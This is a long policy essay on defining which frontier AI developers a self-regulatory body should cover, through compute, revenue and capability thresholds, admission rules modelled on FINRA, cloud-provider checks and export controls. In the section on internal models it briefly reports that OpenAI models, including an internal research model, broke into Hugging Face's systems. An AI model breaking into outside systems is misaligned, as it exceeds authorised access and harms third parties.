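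Many models use only some of their parameters, called active parameters, for each token, but the Commission offers the formula for models that use all of them. If the 400 billion were the active parameters of a model with 2 trillion in all, putting the larger number into the formula would give 4.8 × 10^26, five times the correct figure. A statute should specify active parameters or require developers to count the operations performed.

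A developer can also calculate its compute from its hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Using the Commission's assumptions for a common Nvidia chip (a top speed of 989 trillion operations per second, half of it achieved in practice), 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP takes about 54 million chip-hours, or 45 days on 50,000 chips. An inspector could compare the chip-hours with electricity or cloud computing bills.

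Neither method is exact. The Commission accepts estimates within 30 percent, so the model in the example might have used between 6.7 × 10^25 and 1.25 × 10^26. A developer whose estimate falls 4 percent short of a line can't be sure it is below the line. The law could require any developer within 30 percent of the line to report its estimate and how it made it. This would take little work and make convenient underestimates harder to hide.

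### How many developers are above each line

The research group Epoch AI has identified 33 models that probably used at least 10^25 FLOP, in a list that runs to about the middle of 2025. They come from 12 developers, including Huawei, France's Mistral and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Only two of the models, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10^26 FLOP.

Epoch could not rule out that another 22 models are over the lower line. It calls its compute estimate for Claude Opus 4 speculative, with a likely range from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Developers often do not publish enough to calculate compute, so Epoch infers it for some models from their test scores. When Epoch tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An outsider therefore often cannot tell whether a model near the line is over it.

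The count has certainly grown since then. In Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), researchers forecast the number of notable models above 10^26 FLOP under three assumptions about investment and competition:

| Scenario | Start of 2027 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | About 80 | 528 |

These forecasts date from May 2025 and exclude unannounced models. Thomas's count of only a handful on the market in July 2026 seems closer to the conservative scenario.

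A fixed compute line soon covers far more than the frontier. In the median forecast, the compute used in the largest training run grows by a factor of 4.6 a year, or about tenfold every 18 months. In 2030, only about 11 new models would use more than a tenth as much compute as the largest one. A legislature that wants to cover only the leaders would have to keep raising the line, but one that worries about a particular ability, such as help with a biological weapon, might want to keep it fixed, because older models do not become safer when newer ones overtake them.

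### Other ways to draw the line

Training compute became popular partly because the alternatives have problems of their own.

| Measure | Catches | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Developers planning very large training runs | Small models with dangerous abilities |
| Revenue | Established companies | Well-funded startups with few sales |
| Spending on AI research | Startups before they have customers | Developers that copy others' work cheaply |
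| Number of users | Models that could influence many people | Powerful models with few users |
| Tested capability | Dangerous models of any size | Models that nobody has tested properly |
| Designation by name | Cases that fit no formula | Developers that officials have not noticed |

California has told its Department of Technology that, when it recommends changes to SB 53's definitions, it should look for a simple test that outsiders can verify and that ideally lets developers tell before training whether the law will cover them. A training compute threshold is simple and lets developers tell in advance, but it is hard for outsiders to verify. Revenue is easy to verify for a public company, but the test uses the previous year's revenue, so a company can release a model that takes over the market and not count as large until the following January.

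Capability is the best measure in principle, because it is most closely related to the harm. CERRE (2025), a European think tank, argues that compute may quickly become a poor proxy for risk. But a developer cannot test a model before training it, and a regulator cannot demand a test from a developer it does not yet cover. Good testing also takes experts, and the EU's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when its new powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). An industry-funded SRO could afford more staff, but it would still need a measure that is easier to apply to decide whom to test first.

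CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes a proposal from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre to treat the number of people using a model as a sign of its risk to society. This suits harms that grow with the audience, such as misinformation or bias, but it would be a poor way to find a model that one laboratory uses to design viruses.

A spending threshold has the opposite weakness to a compute threshold, because a fixed dollar amount buys more computing every year. At $2 per chip-hour, 10^26 FLOP would cost about $110 million on the assumptions above, close to New York's abandoned $100 million test. If the price of computing halved, the same training run would cost $55 million, and a law requiring a model to exceed both thresholds, as New York's once did, would no longer cover it.

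### Covering the company instead of the model

When a law covers a company because of one model, it is unclear whether the law also covers the company's other models. A company might sell a large model, a small version of it and a specialized one for programmers, and use a fourth only internally. Each may have a different compute total, but the same people train them all and the same security team protects them. An SRO also admits, inspects and fines companies rather than individual models, and the financial measures in Anthropic's white paper would apply to companies too.

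Covering companies also keeps the enforcer's list short. The 33 models that Epoch counted came from 12 developers, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic made 19 of the models. Even if the number of models above a line rises to 235, most of the new ones may come from companies already on the list.

A company test can also cover a developer that a model test never would. A startup might raise $3 billion, spend $1 billion a year on computing and researchers, train a dozen models with 9 × 10^25 FLOP each, and sell nothing. SB 53 would not treat it as a frontier developer, however many such models it trained. Drafters can find this kind of gap by working out the largest firm that could stay outside a rule, as the drafters of the brokers' $1,000 exemption should have done. A rule that applied to any company spending more than, say, $500 million a year on developing general-purpose AI would cover the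 startup.

The objection to financial tests is that they catch the wrong companies. A bank might spend $500 million on fraud-detection software, so the rule should count only spending on general-purpose models. Accountants would then argue over which salaries and chips to include. Financial tests can also miss a small team with a dangerous model, so a drafter could cover any company that meets either a compute test or a spending test. California instead imposes its heavier duties only on developers that meet both of its tests.

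Wider coverage burdens startups, but Thomas thinks they should be members so that the SRO represents their interests, and notes that taking part costs little compared with frontier-scale computing. This reply is fair for a company spending $1 billion a year but weaker for one that barely crosses the line. Such a company could have lighter duties, as California's smaller frontier developers do.

### Splitting the work among companies

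The remaining danger is that developers will deliberately avoid coverage. They already use most of the techniques below for ordinary reasons, such as making models cheaper to run, but there seems to be no well-documented case of a developer using them to escape a coverage rule. The rules are new, so the lack of cases is only weak evidence that developers won't try.

A developer could divide a large training run between two sister companies. One trains a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and hands it to the other, which adds another 6 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning. Training the finished model took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, but neither company used 10^26 itself. SB 53 combines affiliates' revenue for its revenue test, but its definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that "the person has used", so both companies could argue that they are exempt. New York's definition of a person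 includes a "group of persons acting in concert", which should cover the pair. The EU counts any work that others do on the developer's behalf.

Aggregation closes one way around the line by adding up the compute, spending and revenue of all companies under common control or working to a shared plan, but it can reach too far. If an investment fund controlled an airline with $600 million in revenue and an AI startup with $20 million, California would treat the startup as having at least $620 million in revenue. "Acting in concert" might also describe university researchers who train a model together, though New York exempts academic research at accredited colleges in the state. A drafter could aggregate compute and AI spending broadly but exclude revenue from unrelated businesses.

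### Borrowing another model's training

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on a large one's outputs, so the small model gains some of the large one's abilities with far less compute. The technique is common, and Epoch thinks that OpenAI's small reasoning models, such as o3-mini, probably fell below 10^25 FLOP. OpenAI was still regulated because its larger models were over the line. The predicted problem is that a company will stay under the line by training only small models on the outputs of someone else's large one.

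Suppose a teacher model with a trillion active parameters generates 5 trillion tokens of training text. Generating a token takes about a third as much compute as training on it, or 2 FLOP per parameter, so this uses 10^25 FLOP. Training a student model with 100 billion parameters on the text takes another 3 × 10^24. If the text stays private, the EU counts both, for a total of 1.3 × 10^25, which puts the student over the EU's line. It does not count the compute used to train the teacher. If the developer publishes the text, the EU also leaves out the compute used to generate it, and the student's total falls to 3 × 10^24. The student is far below California's line in both cases.

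The Commission excludes public text because developers may be unable to tell which parts of it came from a model. The same difficulty limits what lawyers call look-through, a rule that would count the teacher model's compute as part of the student model's. If look-through applied to all training data, it would cover nearly every new language model, since the internet is full of AI-generated text. It should therefore apply only when a developer deliberately collects a large quantity of outputs from an identifiable frontier model. Even then, the developer may have collected them secretly and not want to disclose it.

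A developer can instead start with another firm's finished model and keep training it. Under the EU's one-third rule, the developer becomes responsible for the new version only if it adds more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the original used 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, the limit is 3.2 × 10^25. If the developer cannot know or estimate the original's compute, the Commission applies a fallback limit of a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. Oddly, a developer adding 10^25 to this model would therefore be exempt if it knew the original's compute and covered if it did not.

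The rule also allows more modification as the original model gets larger, although a powerful model may need only a little extra training to lose its safeguards. When the Commission wrote the guidelines, it expected few modifications to reach the one-third threshold, and it describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. California's rule seems looser, because a company that modifies a frontier model may not count as a frontier developer unless it uses 10^26 operations of its own.

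A drafter could set a lower fraction, but that would burden companies that adapt models for harmless purposes such as customer service. A better rule could cover a company if its modification removes safeguards or adds a dangerous ability, however much compute it uses. Someone would have to test for that, so the fraction would still help decide which modifications to examine first.

### Giving a model longer to think

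A model can often do better on a hard problem if it works on it for longer, so a developer can use less compute for training and more for each answer. This is already normal. Epoch could not estimate the training compute of OpenAI's o1 and o3 from their test scores because these models use extra compute when they answer. A developer could use the same technique to avoid coverage, by deliberately training a model to just below the line and making up the difference with extra compute when it answers.

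Adding the compute spent on answers to the training total would not solve the problem. A model with 400 billion active parameters that writes a million tokens to answer one question uses about 8 × 10^17 FLOP, so it would need to answer 12.5 million such questions to use 10^25 FLOP. A popular homework helper could therefore cross the line, even though a single dangerous answer would add almost nothing to a model's total.

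Drafters can address this with a capability test that runs the model for as long and as many times as a determined user could afford. It costs more than an ordinary test, and the result can go out of date when users find better ways to run the model. A test based on the company's spending would at least identify developers with enough money to build such models.

### Keeping a model in-house

Models that stay inside a company already pose a danger. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's technical report attributed the "broadest confirmed role" to a research model that only OpenAI staff could use. A law that applied only to released models would not have covered it, even though OpenAI was not keeping it in-house to avoid regulation.

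California and New York avoid this problem because, under their laws, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training. The EU's position is less certain because its rules apply to models that a company places on the market. The Commission's guidelines count a model as placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes essential to a service it sells, or in ways that affect the rights of people in the EU. A model that only helps researchers build the next model might fall outside both descriptions. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four legal routes to covering internal models, but also discusses an exception for scientific research that complicates the question.

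Covering every company that trains or uses a powerful model would close the gap. It would also include some experiments that never leave the laboratory, which the enforcer would have to rely on the company to disclose. The heavier duties could start when employees begin using the model for real work or give it access to outside systems. The company would still need to report the training run, or the enforcer would not know when those duties should start.

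All these rules will miss something, so the law also needs the power of designation that Thomas proposes, which can reach a developer that has combined several ways around the rules or invented a new one. Under this power, a company may not know in advance that it will have to comply, so any appeal should be quick. In the EU, a developer must wait six months before asking the Commission to reconsider a designation, and must offer new reasons. That is a long time for a small company to comply if it was wrongly designated.

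### Who should move the line

Thomas would let the SRO advise on the threshold, but have the supervising agency update it and eventually replace it with a capability test. If existing members set the threshold themselves, they might want to lower it so that small rivals have to pay for the same tests. They might also want to raise it to deny those rivals a vote or exempt their own older models. They could sincerely believe that either change was good for safety.

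Governments also favor some companies over others. In July 2025 France and Germany were pressing for a higher EU threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. They may have been right, since experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the threshold, but their reason had little to do with how dangerous the models were. A president who wanted to help a particular company might put the same pressure on an American agency.

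The choice also affects how fast the line can move, though an agency that can move it quickly may not do so. In California, the Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions, starting by January 1, 2027, and the legislature has to enact them. The AI Act lets the Commission itself change the EU's threshold through a type of regulation called a delegated act, but the Commission had not done so more than a year after the French and German campaign.

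Both systems also tend to move the coverage line as the frontier advances. California's department must consider how to keep the definition of a frontier model focused on "the frontier of artificial intelligence development". The EU defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the Commission expects the level to rise. Yet California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models behind the frontier may one day pose a catastrophic risk.

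Raising the line exempts every model between the old number and the new one, and the agency should have to justify it as an exemption. Before raising the line from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, for example, the agency could list the models and companies that would drop out, test a sample of the models for the abilities that worry the legislature, and take comments from the SRO and the public. Lowering the line should also require evidence, but the agency could do it temporarily in an emergency. The statute could also require the agency to decide every year whether to change the number and to give its reasons, even if it leaves the number alone.

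## Finding and admitting new firms

An AI developer can cross the coverage line without anyone outside the company noticing, because it needs no license and no shared database records its training runs. A broker, by contrast, has to register with the SEC before it trades, which puts it on a government list. The law firm Katten points out that a company trading its own money could stay off that list by concluding that it is not legally a dealer. But FINRA monitors all trading in listed stocks and options, as the SEC (2023) notes, so even that company's trades would be visible.

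### Signs of a new developer

An enforcer could learn of a new developer in several ways, but the law required few of them in 2026.

| Signal | What the enforcer learns | Did a law require it in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of a large training run | Who is building a model, before it is finished | In the EU, above 10^25 FLOP; not under the American state laws |
| Report from a cloud provider | Who is renting enough chips | Not under the American state laws |
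| Fundraising | Who can afford a large run | Usually a short SEC filing for private share sales, which need not mention AI training |
| Release of a model | Who has already built one | Yes, in California |

The EU's AI Act gives the earliest warning. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the Act's threshold, which can be before training ends. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. It treats a company as a frontier developer from the start of training. But the company doesn't have to identify itself until it releases a model, and then only by publishing a report on its own website.

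New York and Illinois will have registers from January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's text requires large developers to name their owners and three contacts and to renew the statement every two years. In Illinois, developers will file with the state's emergency management agency, which may publish a list of large developers that comply, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). Because New York defines large developers by revenue, its register will mostly list well-known companies and will leave out a startup with no sales, whatever the size of its model.

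An AI statute could instead require any company planning a run above the coverage threshold to send the enforcer a one-page notice before it starts. The notice would give the company's name, the location of the computers, the planned compute and the person responsible for security. A careless or secretive company might not send it, so the enforcer should also watch fundraising and model releases. Employees may know about a run before any outsider does. Illinois's law includes whistleblower obligations, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says also take effect in 2027.

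### When a developer should have to join

Suppose a startup trains a model from January to March, lets its staff use it from April, and releases it in September. The law could require the startup to join before training, before staff use, or before release.

If the startup has to join only before release, its staff have five months in which they can use the model to write software, run experiments and build a more powerful successor. The model can also do harm from inside the company, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, is wary of new regulation but finds it practical, at least in principle, to require labs to evaluate internal models before using them to develop successors. Lorica's doubt is about who would set the criteria. An SRO could set them, but they would bind the startup only if it had joined by April.

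A release rule also depends on what counts as release. New York's definition leaves out giving a model to outsiders mainly to develop or evaluate it. If a membership rule used the same definition, a startup could share its model with dozens of testing partners before joining.

If the startup only has to join before it uses the model internally, the three months of training are not covered. During that time, thieves could steal the partly trained model, and the startup might connect it to other systems for tests. Requiring firms to join before training also closes this gap, but it covers some runs that fail, and a company could end up paying for idle chips while it waits for approval.

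If admission is slow, a developer that applies for membership when it starts training a model can still finish the model before it is admitted. If training took 45 days and the enforcer took 180 days to decide, the model would be ready four and a half months before the developer became a member.

The law can avoid this by making the duties start before the enforcer decides on membership. Rules on security, accident reports and inspections would bind the startup from the day it gave notice of its training run. It could train the model while the enforcer considered its application, but would have to be admitted before its staff used the model for real work.

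### How FINRA admits a firm

A broker applying to FINRA submits its SEC registration form, a business plan, financial projections, written supervisory procedures and fingerprint cards for its registered staff, according to Katten. It also pays an application fee, which FINRA's *Section 4 — Fees* sets at $7,500 for a firm with up to ten registered people and $55,000 for one with more than 5,000. FINRA's staff then usually interview the applicant.

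FINRA's *1014. Department Decision* lists 14 standards. The firm needs enough capital, adequate records and a system for supervising its staff, and each supervisor must have at least one year of direct experience or two years of related experience. Another standard is that FINRA has no information indicating that the firm may evade the rules. Certain kinds of trouble with regulators or the courts create a presumption against the firm, which it can try to rebut.

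FINRA must admit a firm that meets every standard. If the firm falls short, FINRA can refuse it or admit it with restrictions aimed at the specific problem, but it must explain its decision in detail. FINRA must issue the decision within 30 days of the interview or of receiving the last documents, whichever is later.

If a firm has no decision 180 days after applying, it can ask FINRA's board to intervene. The board then has seven days to order an immediate decision or make the staff justify the delay, and it can give the staff up to 90 more days. An applicant never becomes a member just because FINRA misses a deadline.

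A firm that objects to the decision can ask for a review within FINRA before it appeals to the SEC. An admitted firm signs an agreement to obey any restrictions and to get FINRA's approval before changing its owners or its business. The restrictions also bind anyone who later takes over the firm.

An AI enforcer could copy the deadlines and the duty to give reasons, but it should be slower to refuse an applicant. A broker that FINRA refuses cannot trade outside the exchanges, so refusal protects the public in that market. A developer that an AI enforcer refused might keep training models unsupervised. Admitting it with restrictions would usually be safer. For instance, a developer with poor security could join on condition that it kept its model off the internet until an inspector approved its defenses. Limiting the power to refuse would also make it harder for members to keep out a rival.

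FINRA made admission easier for the trading firms that lost their exemption under Rule 15b9-1. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Adopts Short-Form Membership Application for Eligible Firms* describes a shorter form and a partial fee waiver. To qualify, a firm had to have belonged for 12 months to an exchange that had a regulatory contract with FINRA. FINRA expected to process these firms in about 60 days through its existing fast track, compared with six months or more for some ordinary applications. An AI enforcer could similarly accept an audit that a developer had already passed under Illinois law.

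### What membership costs

The SEC put the median cost of joining FINRA at $95,000 for these trading firms, of which $12,500 was the application fee and the rest was legal help. It also estimated what membership would cost them each year:

| Yearly cost | Median of all 64 firms | Median of the 12 largest |
|---|---|---|
| Charge on revenue | $33,656 | $327,870 |
| Charges on trading | $9,760 | $683,473 |
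| Compliance work | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Total | $103,416 | $1,071,343 |

FINRA proposed new fees in November 2024, so the exact amounts are out of date, but they still show how a fixed cost affects firms of different sizes. Compliance work makes up 58 percent of the total cost of membership for the typical firm and less than 6 percent for the typical large one. The charge on revenue implies that the typical firm took in about $22 million a year, so membership would cost it almost half a percent of its revenue, about twice the share that a large firm would pay.

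The difference could be much greater in AI. Suppose that audits, security staff and testing cost every member $5 million a year. A developer with $20 billion in sales would spend 0.025 percent of its sales on membership, while a startup with $20 million in sales would spend 25 percent. The startup may still be able to afford this, since a single training run of 10^26 FLOP might cost it $110 million.

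A long wait could hurt a startup more than membership fees. If the startup spends $10 million a month on staff and rented chips, a six-month wait before it can use its model costs $60 million, as much as 12 years of membership. An enforcer that wants to help new companies should therefore prioritize reducing its own delays over lowering its fees.

### Making membership easier for newcomers

*Scaled fees* charge small firms less. New York will divide its regulator's costs among large developers only, so smaller ones will pay nothing. A sliding scale needs more careful design because it can still take a larger share of a smaller firm's revenue. Under FINRA's 2023 rates, a broker with $50 million in revenue owed about 0.24 percent of it, while one with $491 million owed about 0.07 percent. Lower fees also don't reduce the cost of compliance work, though the SRO could help by lending small members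 its own testers.

*Provisional membership* reduces delay by letting a developer start training as soon as it applies and accepts the enforcer's rules, while the enforcer checks its plans and staff. The developer gets a vote only after full admission. If the enforcer misses its deadline, the supervising agency should decide the application, because automatic admission would let a developer begin using a model that nobody had checked.

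*Phased duties* give a firm time to prepare. Illinois requires disclosure filings from 2027 but delays safety frameworks and outside audits for large developers until 2028. These dates are the same for everyone, so a company that becomes large in 2029 will get no extra time. A permanent law could set deadlines based on the date each company joins, perhaps allowing it a year before its first full audit.

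The objection to all these concessions is that they reward firms for staying small on paper. An established developer could put its newest model in a new company every year and never face a full audit. Counting affiliates' revenue and computing power together prevents this when the companies are under common control, but the same investors could hold stakes too small to count as control. The FRONTIER Act, described in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), would also vary its requirements with the size of the developer.

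In New York's disclosure statement, a privately held developer must list everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or did in the previous five years. An enforcer that asked newcomers for the same list could spot a familiar group of owners behind a new name and refuse the extra time.

This would not help with a small, truly independent company that has a dangerous model. A model stolen from a company with 20 employees is just as dangerous as the same model stolen from a larger one, so concessions should reduce fees and paperwork but leave the safety tests unchanged.

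### Why resignation should not end an investigation

A broker cannot escape a FINRA penalty by resigning. FINRA's *Retention of Jurisdiction* allows a complaint against a former member within two years of its departure, for conduct that began while it was a member. A broker that broke a rule in 2026 and resigned on March 1, 2027, could face a complaint until March 1, 2029. FINRA's *Notice To Members 91-60* shows that the limit used to be one year. The two-year limit took effect in April 1992, and FINRA said that former staff must keep supplying information during those two years.

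A two-year limit may be too short for AI. A developer could hide the results of a failed safety test and resign, and the danger might be discovered only when someone misused the model three years later. The limit could instead run from the day the enforcer discovers the breach, with a longer final cutoff so that former members are not at risk forever. The developer would also have to keep its test records until that cutoff.

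FINRA's rule covers only what a firm did before it left, because a broker that leaves generally cannot keep trading outside the exchanges. But a developer that leaves can keep using the model it trained as a member. An AI statute should therefore apply the enforcer's rules to any former member that still has a covered model. A voluntary body such as SAFA could write a similar promise into its membership contract, but would have to sue to enforce it.

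### Expelling a developer that can still train models

FINRA rarely expels a firm. It expelled 19 between 2020 and 2024, or about four a year out of more than 3,000 members, according to Shumaker's *The Supreme Court Declines to Address Challenges to FINRA Enforcement Proceedings*. It recently expelled Alpine Securities, a Utah broker, for charging an unfair $5,000 monthly account fee, making unauthorized transactions and misusing customers' assets, according to FINRA's *Disciplinary Actions June 2025* (2025). Alpine appealed to the SEC.

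In a separate 2024 case, Alpine won a court ruling that FINRA could not expel it before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. According to the SEC (2025), FINRA responded in June 2025 by changing its rules so that expulsions generally take effect only after the SEC finishes its review or the time to appeal runs out. The change does not delay FINRA's other penalties.

The same division makes sense for AI. Expulsion could destroy a company, so it should wait for the supervising agency. An order to stop running a model should take effect at once if the model is dangerous, with a quick appeal afterward.

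An expelled developer would still have its chips, staff and trained models. If the statute only stopped non-members from selling access, the developer could go on training models and using them in-house without admitting inspectors. The statute should forbid an expelled developer to train or run any model above the threshold, but still apply the security and inspection rules to it for as long as it holds such a model. The same rules should bind anyone who buys the model, since the developer's owners might otherwise sell it to a new company and start again.

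## Using computing power, cloud services and government contracts to bring firms in

A developer outside an SRO still needs chips, and it may also need foreign customers, insurance or government contracts. Whoever controls one of these can refuse to deal with developers that haven't joined. The NFA keeps non-members out of futures trading in much the same way. An AI body without a membership statute would depend on cloud companies, federal agencies and insurers to refuse non-members, and each of these can pressure only the developers that need it.

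### Checking a customer before a large training run

Under the assumptions used earlier, training a model with 10^26 FLOP takes about 56 million chip-hours and costs about $110 million. A developer that rents the chips has to order them in advance, so its cloud provider can learn about the training run before it begins.

Suppose providers checked every customer ordering more than 10 million chip-hours. They would ask for the customer's legal name, its owners and the purpose of the order, then look the customer up in the SRO's register. They would supply the chips only to a member in good standing. If the SRO suspended the customer during the run, providers would cut off the customer's access.

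A developer could avoid the check by ordering 9.4 million chip-hours from each of six providers. To prevent this, providers would have to report smaller orders too, so that the SRO could add them up. Providers would also have to rely partly on what customers told them, because a company can use the same chips to train a model or to run one for its users. A developer with its own data centers would not face the check.

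Providers could write the check into their contracts without any new law. But if they agreed to turn away non-members, a rejected developer might sue them under antitrust law. A government rule would protect them better. The United States has come close to adopting one, but only for foreign customers.

### What American rules require of cloud providers

In January 2024 the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, proposed in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. Providers would also have to report any deal with a foreign customer that could result in a large AI model useful for cyberattacks. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that a provider could not escape this reporting duty by deliberately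 not asking, because the rule would treat willful blindness as knowledge. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists the rule as proposed but not enacted.

The bureau had long held that renting out computing power was not an export. A Chinese company that could not buy advanced American chips could therefore rent them in Malaysia. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the bureau regulate such rentals (Crowell & Moring, 2026). The Senate had still not voted on the bill at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026). IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* warns that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

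The bureau then found a way to act without the bill. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, requires an exporter to get a license before sending advanced chips to an overseas data center if the exporter knows the center will supply a lot of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The rule also covers a data center that takes on such customers after it has the chips. Data centers have to find out who owns their customers.

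Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. The Nvidia chip in the earlier example scores about 15,800 at 16 bits, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. At half their top speed, they would need more than eight years to perform 10^26 operations. The rule therefore applies to customers far too small to train a frontier model quickly. It also counts data centers that operate as one together, which makes it harder to split an order to stay under the threshold.

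The government could use the same technique to support an SRO, licensing chips for a foreign data center on condition that it rents large amounts of computing power only to developers that follow the SRO's rules. But the November rule exists to keep computing power from countries the United States considers a threat, and the bureau might struggle to justify using export law to make a French company join an American industry body. The rule is also limited by geography, so a French developer that rents chips in Norway falls outside both the new customer test and the list of five countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, to which the bureau extended its licensing requirement. A draft rule requiring American approval for AI chip exports to any country would have reached further, but the Commerce Department withdrew it in March, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That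 Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

None of these measures requires American providers to check American customers, so any check on a California firm that refused to join would still depend on providers' own contracts.

### When the cloud provider is a competitor

Some computing providers compete with the developers they would have to check. The State of AI reports that Anthropic has committed to pay SpaceX, which owns xAI, about $1.25 billion a month for computing power through 2029. Anthropic also depends on Amazon and Google, both of which own stakes in it and develop their own models.

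If SpaceX had to confirm Anthropic's standing before each large run, it could help xAI release its model first by replying slowly. If the SRO suspended Anthropic, SpaceX would be tempted to keep serving it, because cutting it off would cost SpaceX $1.25 billion a month. A provider might therefore be too strict about small disputes and too lenient about serious ones.

Events in June 2026 gave developers some reason to worry about this. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House about the safeguards on Anthropic's newest models shortly before the government restricted the models. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, would not confirm the report when a member of Congress asked about it, and said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". Jassy may have had good reason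 for concern, but it is hard to take a supplier's warning about a rival's product at face value.

The provider should therefore have no discretion. The SRO would keep the register, the provider would check it for a yes or no, and the supervising agency would hear complaints. The provider would need to know the size of the order but not how the developer planned to train its model. A deadline of a day or two for the lookup would also keep a provider from using delays to hurt a competing developer.

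### Charging non-members for the SRO's work

Thomas proposes a charge on computing power that cloud companies would pass on to their customers, so firms that refused to join the SRO would still help pay for it. Thomas would have Congress set a minimum and a maximum for the charge, as a percentage of spending on computing, to keep the SRO from being underfunded or growing without limit.

Suppose the SRO costs $100 million a year and the five developers in the earlier example each spend $10 billion a year on computing. If the SRO relies on dues and one developer stays out, the other four pay $25 million each. With a charge of 0.2 percent on computing, each of the five pays $20 million, so a developer saves nothing on fees by staying out.

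That removes a minor reason for staying out. The holdout still gains $400 million each time it releases a model a month before its competitors, and paying the charge does not require it to test anything. The charge also needs a statute, because a private body cannot tax companies that do not belong to it.

A charge that applied only to rented computing power would fall on startups but miss some of the richest developers, which run their own data centers. Congress could also count the computing power a company supplies to itself, valued at the market price of renting the same chips.

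### Making membership a condition of government contracts

The government can decide what it buys, so it can attach conditions to a contract without a law that regulates the whole industry. The Trump administration already tries to influence AI models this way, through executive orders intended to keep "woke" AI out of the federal government (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Thomas proposes that agencies buy AI only from developers that comply with safety standards written by the SRO and approved by CAISI. A developer could comply without joining the SRO, much as a power company can follow NERC's standards without being a member.

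Direct sales of AI to the government are small. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) puts the Pentagon's spending on commercial AI in 2025 at nearly $200 million, and objects that AI faces nothing like the tests a new weapon has to pass. Even if all the money had gone to Anthropic, it would have been less than half a percent of the $47 billion a year the company was taking in by mid-2026. That spending is also only half of what the last holdout in the example gains from a single release.

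The indirect effects can be much larger. Figma, a design software company, told investors in May that a federal ban on Anthropic could hurt its own government sales because it had built features on Anthropic's model Claude (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others*, 2026). A condition that applied to every model inside a product sold to the government could therefore reach a developer with no government contracts. The developer might offer a separate, compliant model to customers that sell to the government and leave its other models outside the SRO's rules. To prevent this, the condition would have to cover the whole company.

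### The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic

Figma's warning arose from a dispute that tested how much pressure the government can apply as a customer. Anthropic refused to drop its opposition to mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the Defense Department moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, and MLex's *Anthropic confirms official US supply chain risk designation* reports that the department later made the label official. Anthropic said Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had implied that companies doing business with the military would have to stop doing business with Anthropic.

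Anthropic told a court it could lose billions of dollars, according to MLex's *Anthropic could lose billions from US government retaliation, company says*. It still sued rather than change its position. On August 27 a federal court in California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to the timeline in AllMind AI's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026).

The government can therefore use its contracts to threaten far more of a developer's revenue than the contracts are worth, and still fail if the developer has other customers and a good legal argument. The department singled out one company after a dispute with it. A condition would look much less like punishment if it applied equally to every seller and agencies announced it before asking for bids, though the Constitution limits such conditions too.

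The dispute also shows that a government can use its purchasing power against safety measures. Anthropic wanted to keep restrictions on its models that its government customer wanted removed. An SRO that relied on federal contracts to bring firms in would be vulnerable if an agency decided that the SRO's standards interfered with a purchase.

### Restricting two models by letter

The government had more success with export controls. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters report that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone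 because it could not verify users' nationality in real time.

On June 26 the department let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5. On June 30 it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. Meanwhile OpenAI, under pressure from the administration, had limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of government-vetted customers, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

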